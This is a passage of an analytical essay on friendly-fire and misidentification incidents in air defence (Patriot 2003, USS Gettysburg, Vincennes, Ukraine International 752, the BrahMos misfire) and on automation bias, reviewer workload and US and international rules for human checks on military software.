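In the conditions of 2003, caution prevents about 37 false alarms and lets less than one extra missile through. On the night of the mass attack, it prevents less than one false alarm and lets nine extra missiles through. The Patriot crews of 2003 used the quick approach in conditions that favoured caution. According to the Defense Science Board, their largely automatic procedures and training to trust the software would have suited heavy missile attacks, which never came.

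Commanders can't rely on a setting chosen in advance, because the balance may change within minutes. The board expected future wars to require defence against missiles and aircraft at the same time, and recommended giving operators more control.

### USS Gettysburg

Missiles and friendly aircraft arrived together in the Red Sea in December 2024. The cruiser USS Gettysburg ran air defence for the ships around the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman. Hours after American jets attacked Houthi forces in Yemen, the Houthis fired drones and anti-ship cruise missiles at the group, sooner than the crew had expected.

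TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes the incident, based on the Navy's investigation. In the early hours of 22 December, the cruiser's crew mistook a Super Hornet for a cruise missile as the jet approached the carrier to land, and fired. The jet's two airmen saw the cruiser's missile turn towards them and ejected before it hit. A second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind another Super Hornet. The crew also targeted a third jet but did not fire, according to Air Force Times.

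The cruiser's IFF had been failing intermittently. It displayed out-of-date replies, left out replies in Mode 5 (a newer encrypted mode), and did not match replies to tracks from the network ships use to share radar data. Link 16, the radio network on which ships and aircraft exchange positions, had also been failing for weeks and was down for about three hours that evening. A radar aircraft overhead had problems with its radar, and the cruiser had kept its own radar coverage reduced until shortly before it fired so that a helicopter could land.

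Several sailors told investigators about the frequent IFF trouble, but the people on duty at the time did not know that the system wasn't working. TWZ reports that nobody had properly passed information about the failures up the chain of command. This gap mattered as much as the fault itself. Suppose one in ten unknown objects near the ship is a missile, and working IFF gets a reply from 99% of friendly aircraft. An object that doesn't reply is then a missile with odds of

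(1 / 9) × (1 / 0.01) = 100 to 9, or about 92%

If IFF is down, no aircraft's reply reaches the display, so the lack of a reply leaves the chance at 10%. Sailors who wrongly believe that IFF is working will see the same screen and draw the conclusion that would be right if it were.

The crew probably also misjudged the base rate of friendly aircraft in the air. Air Force Times reports that the ship's system had tagged the two jets the Gettysburg fired at as "unknown", and that observers on board thought all friendly aircraft had landed. If they had, anything still flying towards the carrier would have to be hostile. But commanders had given some returning strike jets the extra job of hunting drones, which surprised the captain. The investigators blamed an "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working, and distractions among the people on watch. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames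 crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* similarly reports that the crew trusted the ship's data too much.

There were still ways to notice the mistake. Someone radioed "Stop shooting at us", but the officer supervising the battle for the strike group did not order a ceasefire for almost five minutes. The carrier group's lawyer noticed friendly tracks where the crew had seen a cruise missile, but only after the shooting had begun.

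The investigation put most of the blame on the captain. It concluded that the decision to fire was wrong given all the information available, and that the captain could have understood and reduced the risks from the faulty equipment and the poorly prepared crew. The Navy removed Captain Justin Hodges from command in January 2025.

Other Navy findings make it harder to blame one person. Officers told reporters that the IFF software fault affected the wider fleet, and that the Navy had since spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis, the combat system on these ships. The Gettysburg had operated with the carrier group on only seven of the previous 45 days. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, admitted failing to assess the risk that had built up in the group. The captain had the final chance to prevent the shot, but the Navy had sent the ship into battle with an unreliable IFF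 system and little practice with the pilots it was protecting. The incident is best classified as a failure of people and ordinary automation.

### Kuwait and the Strait of Hormuz

On the third day of the war with Iran in 2026, three American F-15E jets went down over Kuwait. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) reports that Kuwaiti air defences shot them down by mistake during attacks by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. All six crew members ejected safely.

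The shots that hit the US F-15s probably came from another aircraft, although "air defences" suggests a missile battery. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reported that investigators no longer favoured ground fire as the explanation. NDTV's *US F-15 Fighters Shot Down By Kuwaiti F-18 That Launched 3 Missiles* relays a Wall Street Journal report, citing a US official, that one Kuwaiti pilot fired three missiles while Iranian drones were entering the country.

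A fighter pilot, unlike a battery crew, can fly closer and look. A former US Air Force pilot told Air & Space Forces Magazine that pilots normally send an IFF signal and, if there is no friendly reply, identify the aircraft by sight. Even an aircraft that doesn't reply must show hostile intent before a pilot attacks it. The former pilot found the incident "perplexing" because an F-15E is hard to mistake for an Iranian aircraft. It is unclear whether the jets' IFF was on. Fear may have played a part, because an Iranian drone had killed six American soldiers in Kuwait the day before.

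The newest account of these losses, *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026), reported in September that the Congressional Research Service, which provides analysis to Congress, lists all three jets as lost to friendly fire (a mistaken attack on one's own or allied forces). It adds little about the cause. On the available evidence, the losses were mainly a human failure, though faulty or inactive IFF may have contributed.

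Another American jet, an F-16, went down off Oman on 4 December 2026, and a drone boat rescued the pilot. President Trump said the same day that the jet might have been hit or had a fault. Iran denied responsibility and suggested that the Americans had shot down their own aircraft. Gordon (2026), in *Friendly Fire Believed Responsible for Downed F-16 Near Iran*, reported the next day that people familiar with the initial review suspected another American fighter had shot it down.

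Central Command confirmed on 6 December that the pilot had ejected because of "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft", according to CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz*. The shot followed Iranian drone and missile threats to ships and American forces. The finding is preliminary while the full investigation continues. It attributes the shot to another U.S. aircraft but doesn't establish whether the mistake came from a sensor, IFF, a radio message or a pilot, so the failure can't yet be classified.

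The Pentagon announced the same day that it would replace the term "friendly fire" with "incorrect targeting" (Toropin, 2026, *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*). The new term is less precise in ordinary English, because it could also describe the strike on the school at Minab.

No published finding shows that AI played a role in any of these shootdowns. The Patriot and Gettysburg inquiries describe faulty equipment, rule-based software and human mistakes. Too little is public about the Kuwait and F-16 cases to rule out that a learned system contributed, but nobody has reported that one did.

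### Why Patriot crews engage aircraft manually

After 2003 the US Army changed how Patriot crews may fire. According to the Army manual quoted by Brookings, crews can engage aircraft, helicopters and cruise missiles only in manual mode, to reduce the risk of friendly fire. They may use either mode against ballistic and anti-radiation missiles, but typically use the automatic one.

The rule makes sense because a crew usually has time to decide whether to fire on a jet but may not with a ballistic missile. However, it depends on the computer's classification, and in 2003 the computer classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile and the Hornet as a ballistic missile. A crew following the new rule could still have engaged both in automatic mode. Narrower classification criteria and better communications would have given those pilots more protection. The U.S. Army reported both kinds of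 change in 2004, including satellite radios at battalion level and software that classifies objects better.

Manual control also has a weakness, as the Hornet case showed, because it relies on the operator to catch the system's errors. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who helped the Army study the shootdowns, wrote that people are very poor at monitoring an automated system and stepping in when it fails. If an operator approves every recommendation, manual control slows the response but doesn't prevent mistakes.

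The delay matters most against drones and cruise missiles. Suppose a crew has two minutes' warning of a cruise missile attack and must fire at least 30 seconds before impact. An operator who spends 15 seconds on each target can make six decisions in the remaining 90 seconds. If 30 missiles arrive together, the operator will not reach 24 of them. Other batteries could share the work, and a commander could approve fire at a whole group, but group approval reduces the attention each target gets. The operator has more time against slow drones, but an enemy can send more of them.

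*Patriots Hold Your Applause* cites a report by Victoria Samson of the Center for Defense Information, which found that Patriot systems in 2003 could not handle Iraq's low-flying cruise missiles. If hills delay radar detection of such a missile, operators have little warning time, and a rule requiring manual control uses up some of it.

One alternative is to wait for better evidence and accept more risk to the equipment. Larry Lewis, who wrote the Center for Naval Analyses study, recommends this for uncrewed systems. Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado. The argument is weaker for a Patriot battery, because its soldiers work close to the radar and may be protecting a city or an air base. A few seconds' delay in firing at a real missile could lead to more deaths than the two in the Tornado.

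Machine learning might let crews handle more targets by distinguishing drones from jets more reliably. Cruz and colleagues warn that such aids could learn from faulty or old data, and that disagreement between two of them could let a threat through. Good data would be hard to collect. A model trained on the Iraq campaign would have had tens of thousands of friendly flights to learn from, but only nine missile attacks that Patriots engaged, all involving missiles slower than the Scuds of 1991.

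## Which errors people and procedures catch

The operator who approved the shot at the Hornet and the officials who cancelled the boarding of the Chinese ship both had a chance to stop a computer's mistake before it did harm. The officials succeeded because they had time to check where the claim had come from and did so. Many plans for military AI rely on a person to stop such mistakes.

### Four things a reviewer needs

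To stop an error, a reviewer needs time, information that doesn't depend on the system under review, the authority to say no, and a reason to doubt. The crew that shot down the Tornado could have held fire, but they had only about a minute and little to check the computer against. The people who reviewed the Minab site over the years had time but apparently no reason to doubt the old label. On the Gettysburg, the officer with the authority to order a ceasefire was slow to use it.

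If each of the four were present 80% of the time, independently of the others, all four would be present only 41% of the time (0.8⁴). In practice they tend to disappear together, because a reviewer under attack has less time and so no chance to phone another unit, and an impatient commander is harder to refuse. A catch rate measured in a quiet month can therefore greatly overstate the share of errors that reviewers would catch on the first night of a war.

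### A thousand targets in a day

Lyngaas, in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, quotes the retired general Michael Kurilla, who oversaw the American bombing of Iran in 2025. Kurilla said that US Central Command had built a system that let it attack "over a thousand targets every 24 hours", with capacity for more. He also said that more data had created a need for more people to review and approve targets, but the article does not say how many there were. The time available is

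minutes per review = reviewers × minutes each spends reviewing / (targets × reviews per target)

The table assumes 1,000 targets in a day and reviewers who each spend six hours of an eight-hour shift on reviews.

| Reviewers | Minutes if one person reviews each target | Minutes if two people review each target |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2.9 | 1.4 |
| 24 | 8.6 | 4.3 |
| 125 | 45 | 22.5 |

If a proper review takes 45 minutes, including time to search for recent images and check a public map, the command needs 125 reviewers, or 250 to review each target twice.

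Reviewers also have less time per target during busy hours than the average suggests. With 24 reviewers in three shifts, eight are on duty at once. If 100 targets arrive within an hour, each gets 4.8 minutes of review, even if nobody takes a break. A strike on a naval headquarters can wait until morning, but a missile launcher may drive away, so reviewers often have the least time to approve the targets that are hardest to verify.

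Reviewers could use their time better by concentrating on doubtful entries. Suppose ten of the 1,000 entries in the target list are wrong, and 24 reviewers who spend 8.6 minutes on each entry catch four of them. If a program picked out the 100 most doubtful entries, the reviewers could spend 68 minutes on each of those and two minutes on each of the other 900 in the same total time. If eight of the ten errors are among the 100, and reviewers catch 90% of errors there and 10% elsewhere, they will catch about seven. But if the program does no better than picking at random, only about one error will be among the 100, and the reviewers will catch fewer than two in total, compared with four when they give every entry equal time.

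### Trusting the software too much

Even a reviewer with enough time may simply accept the output. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) studied this tendency, known as automation bias, in about 9,000 adults, roughly 1,000 from each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Participants judged whether aircraft in pictures belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they completed ten harder rounds in which parts of the aircraft were hidden and they had seven or ten seconds to answer.

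In most rounds, participants then received a recommendation and could change their answer. It came from a "human analyst" or an "AI algorithm", which the instructions described as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing and training. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right.

Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. If the advice was right as often as it was wrong, it contradicted half of all first answers, whatever the participants' skill. Assuming that participants switched only when the advice contradicted them, they switched in about 46% of those cases.

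The estimated chance of switching after AI advice was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with somewhat more, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn argue that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the technology, while people who know more have learned its limits. Less skilled people also switched more often. Those who got no practice rounds right switched more than 25% of the time after AI advice, compared with 18% for those who got every round right.

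Some of the advice was correct, so switching was sometimes the right choice. A better measure is the share of switches that went from wrong to right, among those that changed whether the answer was correct. Among people who had done badly during practice, this share rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as their background in AI increased. With equal amounts of good and bad advice, people who switched blindly would score around 50%, so the participants who knew more about AI were better at choosing when to follow the advice.

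The experiment has a weakness as evidence about soldiers, because participants had almost no knowledge of their own to set against the advice and nobody would die if they were wrong. During practice, they averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five, or 53%, when guessing would give 50%. Horowitz and Kahn defend using the general public on the grounds that the task required no special expertise, but their results probably apply better to a new analyst with an unfamiliar image than to an experienced air-defence crew.

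The experiment also used simple recommendations, whereas current tools write fluent explanations. The Wharton research on users of language models suggests that the problem persists. Better explanations could help a reviewer find a mistake, but they could also make a wrong answer more convincing.

### Why monitoring is a bad job for people

The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 led the US Army to study this problem in its own crews. In early 2004, the general in charge of air-defence artillery asked the Army Research Laboratory to investigate because he was worried about a "lack of vigilance" and "unwarranted trust in automation", according to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone*. John Hawley led the Army's internal work. According to *Machine Failing*, the project began as a study of the operators' alertness, grew into a review of 20 years of Patriot development, and ended with a warning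 against blaming the operators too much.

Operators miss errors partly because they learn not to check a system that is usually right. If a system is right 999 times in 1,000, an operator who approves everything will be right just as often without any effort, while even one who checks everything carefully will find nothing wrong on most days. When a serious error does occur, the operator has therefore had little practice at finding one.

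Frequent false alarms can produce the same habit. In Military Times, Mikey Dickerson, the first head of the U.S. Digital Service, describes the Therac-25, a 1982 radiation therapy machine whose maker relied on operators to confirm its actions. It often stopped with an obscure error message, and operators pressed "P" to proceed dozens or hundreds of times a day. They did the same when the software really malfunctioned. Six patients received overdoses, and three died.

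Dickerson concludes that the illusion of human oversight is worse than no oversight, because it "creates confidence without control". This is right where designers leave out other safeguards because a person is present, but not as a general rule, since people whose only task was to approve or reject an operation stopped the boarding of the Chinese ship.

Commanders could test whether reviewers catch errors by putting known false targets into the queue, counting how many the reviewers reject, and removing them all after review. Airports test baggage screeners in a similar way with computer-generated images of weapons. The false targets would also give reviewers regular practice at rejecting targets. One might end up on a real strike list, so somebody would have to make sure that no weapon could be assigned to it.

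### Rejecting correct advice

People also make the opposite mistake, called algorithm aversion, of rejecting software's advice despite evidence that it is reliable. In the aircraft experiment, those with the least background in AI were slightly more prone to it than those with a little more. The sailors who ignored maintenance prompts were not showing algorithm aversion at first, because some of the algorithms were wrong, but such experiences can lead people to keep ignoring a system after it is corrected.

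Suppose software identifies 90% of aircraft correctly as friendly or hostile, an operator alone identifies 70%, and their mistakes are independent. When they disagree,

chance that the software is right = (0.9 × 0.3) / (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7) = 79%

An operator who overrules the software whenever they disagree lowers the pair's accuracy from 90% to 70%. But if the aircraft are a new type, and the software's accuracy falls to 50% while the operator's stays at 70%, the software is right in only 30% of disagreements and the operator should overrule it.

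The same person should therefore trust the software in some situations but not others, so a general instruction to be sceptical or trusting will sometimes be wrong. Operators need to know where the software fails. They also need to consider the consequences of each mistake, because rejecting a correct missile warning could kill the crew.

### How one system's error becomes another's input

A reviewer often sees only the last output of a long series of steps. For example, software labels a vehicle, an analyst copies the label into a database, a planning program ranks the entry, and a language model describes it in a briefing. Each step may drop the date, the confidence score or the original picture. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that corrupt or outdated data in decision-support systems can pass directly into decisions to use force, even when a person is formally in control.

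Crews can also misreport correct data. On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air 655 over the Strait of Hormuz and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system correctly showed that the airliner was climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending towards them, as an attacking jet might.

*Machine Failing* recounts one possible explanation. The Vincennes was tracking the airliner as number 4474. Aegis may have automatically switched it to number 4131, which the USS Sides had entered for the same aircraft. The computer then gave number 4474 to an American jet that was landing on a carrier in the Gulf of Oman. When the crew asked for an update on 4474, they would have received accurate information about the jet instead of the airliner. Aegis had no alert for a changed number.

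This reconstruction is uncertain, because the crew may instead have misread falling distance as falling altitude. Either way, the shootdown was a failure of people and ordinary automation, and no machine learning was involved. If the reconstruction is right, checking each part separately would not have revealed the problem, because the sensors, the tracking and the answer to the crew's question could all have been correct.

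A second check adds little if it tends to miss the same errors as the first. Suppose two checks each miss ten out of 100 errors. If their misses are unrelated, only about one error gets past both. But if eight of each check's ten misses happen because both rely on the same outdated photograph, about eight errors get past both.

Agreement between sources can mislead in the same way. Suppose a commander thinks there is a 10% chance that a building is a weapons store, and then receives two reports, each nine times as likely to appear if it is one. If the reports are independent, the odds become

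(1 / 9) × 9 × 9 = 9 to 1, or 90%

If the second report repeats the first, the odds are only 1 to 1, a probability of 50%. The commander can't tell the two situations apart by counting reports. Checking one language model's answer against another's has a similar problem if both learned from much of the same text or read the same faulty document.

Extra equipment can even create false evidence. *Machine Failing* explains that when nearby Patriot radars followed the same aircraft in 2003, their pulses could produce false ballistic-missile tracks, which contributed to the loss of the Hornet. A battery that asked its neighbour to confirm such a track would have been relying on a radar that helped create it.

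Systems can reduce these errors by keeping each claim's source and date attached and warning users when an identity or label changes. Reviewers can then ask for evidence from outside the chain, such as a new photograph or a phone call to the unit that made the original report.

### Three explanations of military accidents

Better checks may not be enough to prevent accidents. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some accidents are unavoidable, or "normal", in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. Complexity means that parts interact in ways nobody foresaw, and tight coupling means that a problem spreads before anyone can intervene. The remedies conflict because fast-moving problems require central control, while unexpected ones require decisions by people on the spot who understand the equipment.

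Researchers who study high-reliability organisations reply that well-run institutions can manage dangerous technology safely. They point to the US Navy's nuclear submarines and aircraft carriers, where crews defer to expertise and learn from small mistakes. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, argues in *Machine Failing* that both sides start too late, because they mainly study systems already in military use. He cites a study of military aviation mishaps that traced 70–90% of safety-relevant decisions to the earliest design stage.

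Ding blames the "waterfall" method of buying software, in which officials fix the requirements first, a contractor builds the system, and the people who will use it test it near the end. By then, changing the basic design is expensive. The table lists the evidence for each explanation, drawn from his findings and the official investigations.

| Accident | Complexity and tight coupling | The organisation | Software acquisition |
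|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes, 1988 | A track number may have changed automatically, with about four minutes to decide | The crew had little experience of using Aegis under stress | The display did not show whether altitude was rising or falling |
| Dhahran, 1991 | A single clock error, which engineers understood | The Army's warning did not say how many hours were too long | Designers assumed that crews would run the system only briefly |
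| Patriot shootdowns, 2003 | Radars produced false tracks, and crews had about a minute | Training taught crews to trust the system | Tests had shown that the computer could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles |
| John S. McCain, 2017 | Steering and engine control could move between stations in a crowded strait | The crew was tired and poorly trained | Developers did not consult the Navy's experts on human users |

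Most of the entries fit all three explanations, so the useful evidence is where the explanations predict different things. Some causes were known beforehand, which counts against the explanation that accidents are unforeseeable. Testers had seen the Patriot confuse aircraft with missiles, but the Army neither corrected the problem nor covered it in training. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the company that built Aegis, had served on ships with earlier combat systems and argued fiercely for a display showing changes in altitude. Without one, sailors had to compare readings from different moments and calculate the change themselves during a battle.

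Hindsight makes such warnings look clearer than they were. A government audit of Aegis is especially valuable because the auditors did their interviews before the Vincennes accident. They found many limits to the tests, and other critics noted that crews could often guess when and from where a simulated attack would come.

The McCain collision is evidence against a simple version of the reliability argument. Researchers in that tradition praise experienced operators who work around official procedures when safety demands it, but the captain's workaround, using the backup steering mode, removed a safeguard.

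However, Ding overstates his case on Dhahran when he writes that a better organisational culture in the Army could not have prevented the failure. Regular restarts would have prevented it, and a warning with a specific restart interval would probably have been enough. The Gettysburg incident also fits both explanations, since the Navy bought faulty identification software and then failed to tell the people on duty that it was faulty.

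His example of success is the evacuation of Kabul in August 2021. The US Air Force used software from Kessel Run, its own development unit, to plan 2,627 flights that carried more than 120,000 people. Kessel Run's programmers worked in short cycles with regular feedback from users. When the number of flights overloaded the software, the programmers fixed it within 12 hours while officers at the operations centre told them what users needed. An earlier programme, begun in 2006, had involved users little even after a decade.

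The case shows that close contact with users can speed up a repair, but it is weak evidence that such contact prevents accidents. It covers one 17-day operation, in which a typical software error might have left an aircraft without a tanker to refuel it. Ding also compares three accidents with one success, all American, so his study can't show how many systems built by the waterfall method never caused an accident.

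The explanations are most useful together. Acquisition determines which faults and confusing displays reach the crew, organisation determines whether anyone reports and corrects them, and tight coupling determines how long the crew has to respond when acquisition and organisation have both failed. Machine learning makes frequent updates harder, because retraining a model to fix one mistake can introduce another, and somebody must test the model again each time.

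### Which American rules require a check

The main American rule, Department of Defense *Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), covers autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapons. It requires weapon designs to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve every shot. Lyngaas notes that the directive leaves open what is appropriate.

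The directive's larger gap is that it does not cover decision-support software. It applies to a drone that picks its own target, but not to a program that recommends the same target to an officer, even if the officer approves the target in 20 seconds. It therefore did not cover the software involved at Minab or in the Chinese ship report.

The directive may soon change. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days and yearly reviews after that. The update was due in early September, but there was no sign of it by early December. A statement from the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego quotes the memorandum's aim to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", which suggests that the update could weaken some checks. The April targeting doctrine also suggests that checks could weaken. According to NDTV, it foresees that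 the speed of future wars may require "completely autonomous systems", although it also calls for clear ethical guidelines without supplying them.

Congress has required more assessment of the software itself. Section 1533 of the defence law for fiscal year 2026, enacted in December 2025, creates a Pentagon team to assess AI models. AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions* gives deadlines of June 2026 for the team and June 2027 for a framework with standards for performance, testing, security and ethical use. The second deadline falls about 16 months after the start of the war with Iran. The Pentagon must assess major systems by 2028, and the team ends by 2030, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025).

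Other sections of the law increase congressional oversight of autonomous weapons, including waivers under the directive, and require intelligence agencies to track how well their AI systems work. According to Lawfare, the agencies must also set testing standards that reflect the risk of each use. These checks on a system before or during its service could reveal that a chatbot often invents cargo, but they don't require anyone to verify a particular report.

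The Pentagon does require such a check for code. Under rules that took effect on 8 September 2026, described in MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, developers must treat AI-generated code as unverified, and a person must review and approve any AI-generated change to safety-critical functions. A similar rule for intelligence would require an analyst to treat a chatbot's claim as unverified until someone had opened the original source.

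Voluntary guidelines have had mixed results. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a GAO review of ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four of the ten officials surveyed said their project's requirements did not match the department's 2021 principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment. The office that helps teach these principles had filled three of its ten posts. Some projects were in early stages, so a few of these gaps may close.

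The Senate Armed Services Committee has proposed firmer rules in its defence bill for 2027. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Arms Control Association, 2026) reports that the bill would require that operators can supervise and stop the systems it covers, and that the systems record the data and logic behind each choice of target. The Pentagon would also keep a central record of failures and near misses, which would help fill the gaps in the evidence on error rates. The office that would test whether the systems work in realistic conditions faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

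The bill is not yet law. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) reported on 17 November that the House had passed its own version but the full Senate had not voted, and that committee staff were negotiating a compromise. If Congress does not pass a final version by 3 January 2027, both bills expire.

### International law and the Geneva talks

Whatever software is involved, Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions obliges those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but Lyngaas explains that American commanders must still minimise civilian casualties as far as feasible. The word "feasible" weakens these requirements, because a command that chooses to attack 1,000 targets in a day leaves less time to verify each one. The European Union's AI Act adds no stricter requirement, because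 it exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes.

The draft text on autonomous weapons at UN talks in Geneva in September 2026 included a more specific rule, that a person must verify targets identified by AI before an attack. According to Adevărul's *SUA și Rusia au slăbit regulile privind controlul armelor autonome*, a Romanian account of reporting by The Washington Post, American and Russian delegates pressed for changes for about 15 hours on the last day and got this rule removed, along with a requirement that the weapons work predictably and reliably. The talks were advisory, so the original wording would not have bound any government unless states later turned it into a treaty.

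## The same error in peacetime, in a crisis and in war

A rule that a person must verify each target helps only when somebody intends to attack. If an armed drone crosses a border by mistake, nobody has chosen a target there, and the first people who can limit the damage may be foreign radar operators who don't know the crossing is a mistake. Their response depends heavily on relations between the two governments at the time.

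### One drone, three borders

Suppose a navigation fault sends an armed drone across a border at 50 metres per second, towards an air base 30 km away. The operators have ten minutes. They see a small object that does not answer the radio and is flying straight at the base. In this invented example, an attacking drone is four times as likely to fly such a course as a lost one, so

odds of an attack = odds before anyone saw the course × 4

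| Setting | Share of armed drones crossing this border that are attacking | Chance of an attack, given the course |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly states | 1 in 10,000 | 0.04% |
| Rivals on alert | 1 in 5 | 50% |
| States at war | 99 in 100 | 99.7% |

The radar picture is the same in all three rows. If the two countries are friendly, the operators can assume a fault, call the neighbouring country and use the ten minutes to warn residents or shoot the drone down. The remaining dangers are the warhead and a domestic dispute over who let the drone through, as in the Baltic states.

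When rivals are on alert, deciding to shoot down the drone is easier than judging whether more are coming. A cautious commander might launch the base's jets and move missile batteries forward. The drone's owner, who may not yet know that it is lost, would then see what looks like preparation for an attack. When a conflict grows this way, because one side misreads an act the other did not intend as hostile, it is called inadvertent escalation.

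In a war, the operators fire immediately, and the owner's mistake may go unnoticed among the day's real attacks. A stray drone therefore probably does the most political damage in a crisis. It does less harm to relations between states that are already fighting, unless it hits something both had been sparing, such as a capital city or a neutral country. Other errors get worse in war, because defenders who fire immediately will sometimes fire at an airliner.

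### Why a crisis also produces more errors

Tension makes each error more harmful. It also makes errors more likely, because crews expect an attack and have less time to check. These effects multiply, so if crews make twice as many errors, colleagues miss five times as large a share of them, and each missed error does ten times as much harm, expected harm rises a hundredfold.

The USS Vincennes's shootdown of Iran Air 655 on 3 July 1988 shows both effects. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) describes the months of tension before it. After an Iraqi jet hit the frigate USS Stark in 1987, killing 37 sailors, the Navy revised its rules to stress that a captain need not wait for an attacker to shoot first. This response to one missed threat made later false alarms more dangerous. Intelligence reports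 warned of an assault around the Fourth of July weekend in 1988, and Iran had just moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, an airfield that airliners also used.

The Vincennes was fighting Iranian small boats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, 27 minutes behind schedule. A sailor checked the airliner's identification signal and read a code that Iranian F-14s used, which the airliner was not sending. The equipment had stayed pointed at the airfield instead of following the aircraft, so it may have picked up a military plane on the ground. The sailor announced an F-14, and the ship's system labelled the airliner as one from then on.

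The crew took seven minutes and five seconds from first detecting the airliner to deciding to fire. Captain Will Rogers heard of a possible threat about four minutes before the decision and had less than a minute to make the final decision. By then a petty officer was wrongly shouting that the aircraft was descending, and the officer advising Rogers passed this on without checking the display in front of him.

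General George Crist of Central Command thought the last report of a descent may have been pivotal, but Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it was unlikely to have been decisive. Crowe argued that without the F-14 label the aircraft would have stayed "unidentified assumed hostile", and the crew would probably have acted the same way. If Crowe was right, the alert mattered more than the false code, because an unknown aircraft that day was presumed hostile until proven otherwise.

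A Navy medical team suggested "scenario fulfillment" as the cause, in which people who expect an attack reject data that doesn't fit. *Machine Failing* reports that later studies instead blamed too much information and awkward displays. The remedy depends on which explanation is right, because better displays won't correct a false expectation. But a sea battle makes both problems worse.

### Ukraine International Airlines 752

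Iran made a similar mistake near Tehran on 8 January 2020. An American drone had killed the Iranian general Qasem Soleimani five days earlier, and Iran had fired ballistic missiles at American forces in Iraq a few hours before the mistake. Iranian air defence crews expected the United States to retaliate, but the authorities kept the airspace open to airliners.

Iran's accident investigators found in their final report, published in 2021, that the crew of a mobile air-defence unit had failed to realign its radar with north after moving the unit, which left its bearings wrong by more than 100 degrees. A Boeing 737 climbing out of Tehran's main airport therefore seemed to be approaching the city from another direction. The operator tried to report the target, but the message did not get through, and he fired without the required permission. Two missiles killed all 176 people on board. The commander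 of the Revolutionary Guards' aerospace force said the operator had mistaken the plane for a cruise missile and had ten seconds to decide.

The investigators attributed the shootdown to human error, and nobody has reported that machine learning was involved. A misaligned radar would have been a routine fault on a quiet day, when someone could have noticed that every airliner appeared in the wrong place. A Canadian government team that reviewed the evidence in 2021 found no sign of a premeditated attack but blamed reckless decisions by Iranian officials, above all the decision to leave the airspace open. If they had closed it, there would have been no airliner for a frightened operator with a bad radar to misidentify.

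### The missile India fired by mistake

On 9 March 2022, an Indian crew accidentally launched a BrahMos supersonic cruise missile into Pakistan. It flew 124 km inside the country in less than four minutes and crashed near Mian Channu. It carried no warhead and killed nobody, but it damaged property and passed through altitudes that airliners use.

India said nothing in public until 11 March, after Pakistan's military had described the flight at a press conference. It then called the launch "deeply regrettable" and blamed a technical malfunction during routine maintenance. An Indian inquiry later found that officers had departed from standard procedures, so the launch is best classified as a human failure. The air force dismissed three of the officers.

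The incident between two nuclear-armed rivals drew no return fire, partly by luck. If a live warhead had landed on a school, Pakistan's government would have been under great pressure to retaliate. The fact that there was only one missile also suggested an error. A state opening a war would be expected to fire many missiles at air bases and headquarters, but this one came down near a provincial town. Pakistan's radars had tracked the whole flight, so its commanders could see that nothing followed it.

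Timing also helped, because the two armies had renewed a ceasefire along their disputed frontier in Kashmir a year earlier and it was holding. Pakistan protested and demanded a joint investigation, but did not get one. In May 2025, India attacked Pakistani air bases with BrahMos missiles during four days of fighting, when an accidental launch would have looked exactly like a deliberate one.

### Does it matter whether a person was on board?

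Some evidence suggests that governments react more calmly to losing an uncrewed machine than a crewed one. Turkey shot down a stray Russian drone in October 2015, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. Lin-Greenberg (2022) used these two cases in *Wargame of Drones* to introduce a controlled test of the idea.

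In one experiment, 28 people with military experience worked in seven randomly assigned teams. Each team had 30 minutes to plan a response after a fictional country shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft. Four teams read that it was an unarmed Predator drone. The other three read that it was a crewed plane and that all four people aboard had died. None of the teams that lost a drone recommended military strikes, and all three that lost a crew did.

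There were only seven teams, but all three with dead crews recommended strikes and none of the other four did. If the type of aircraft made no difference and three teams were going to recommend strikes anyway, the chance that they would be exactly those three is 1 in 35, or about 3%. Lin-Greenberg also reports supporting evidence from a survey experiment with military officers.

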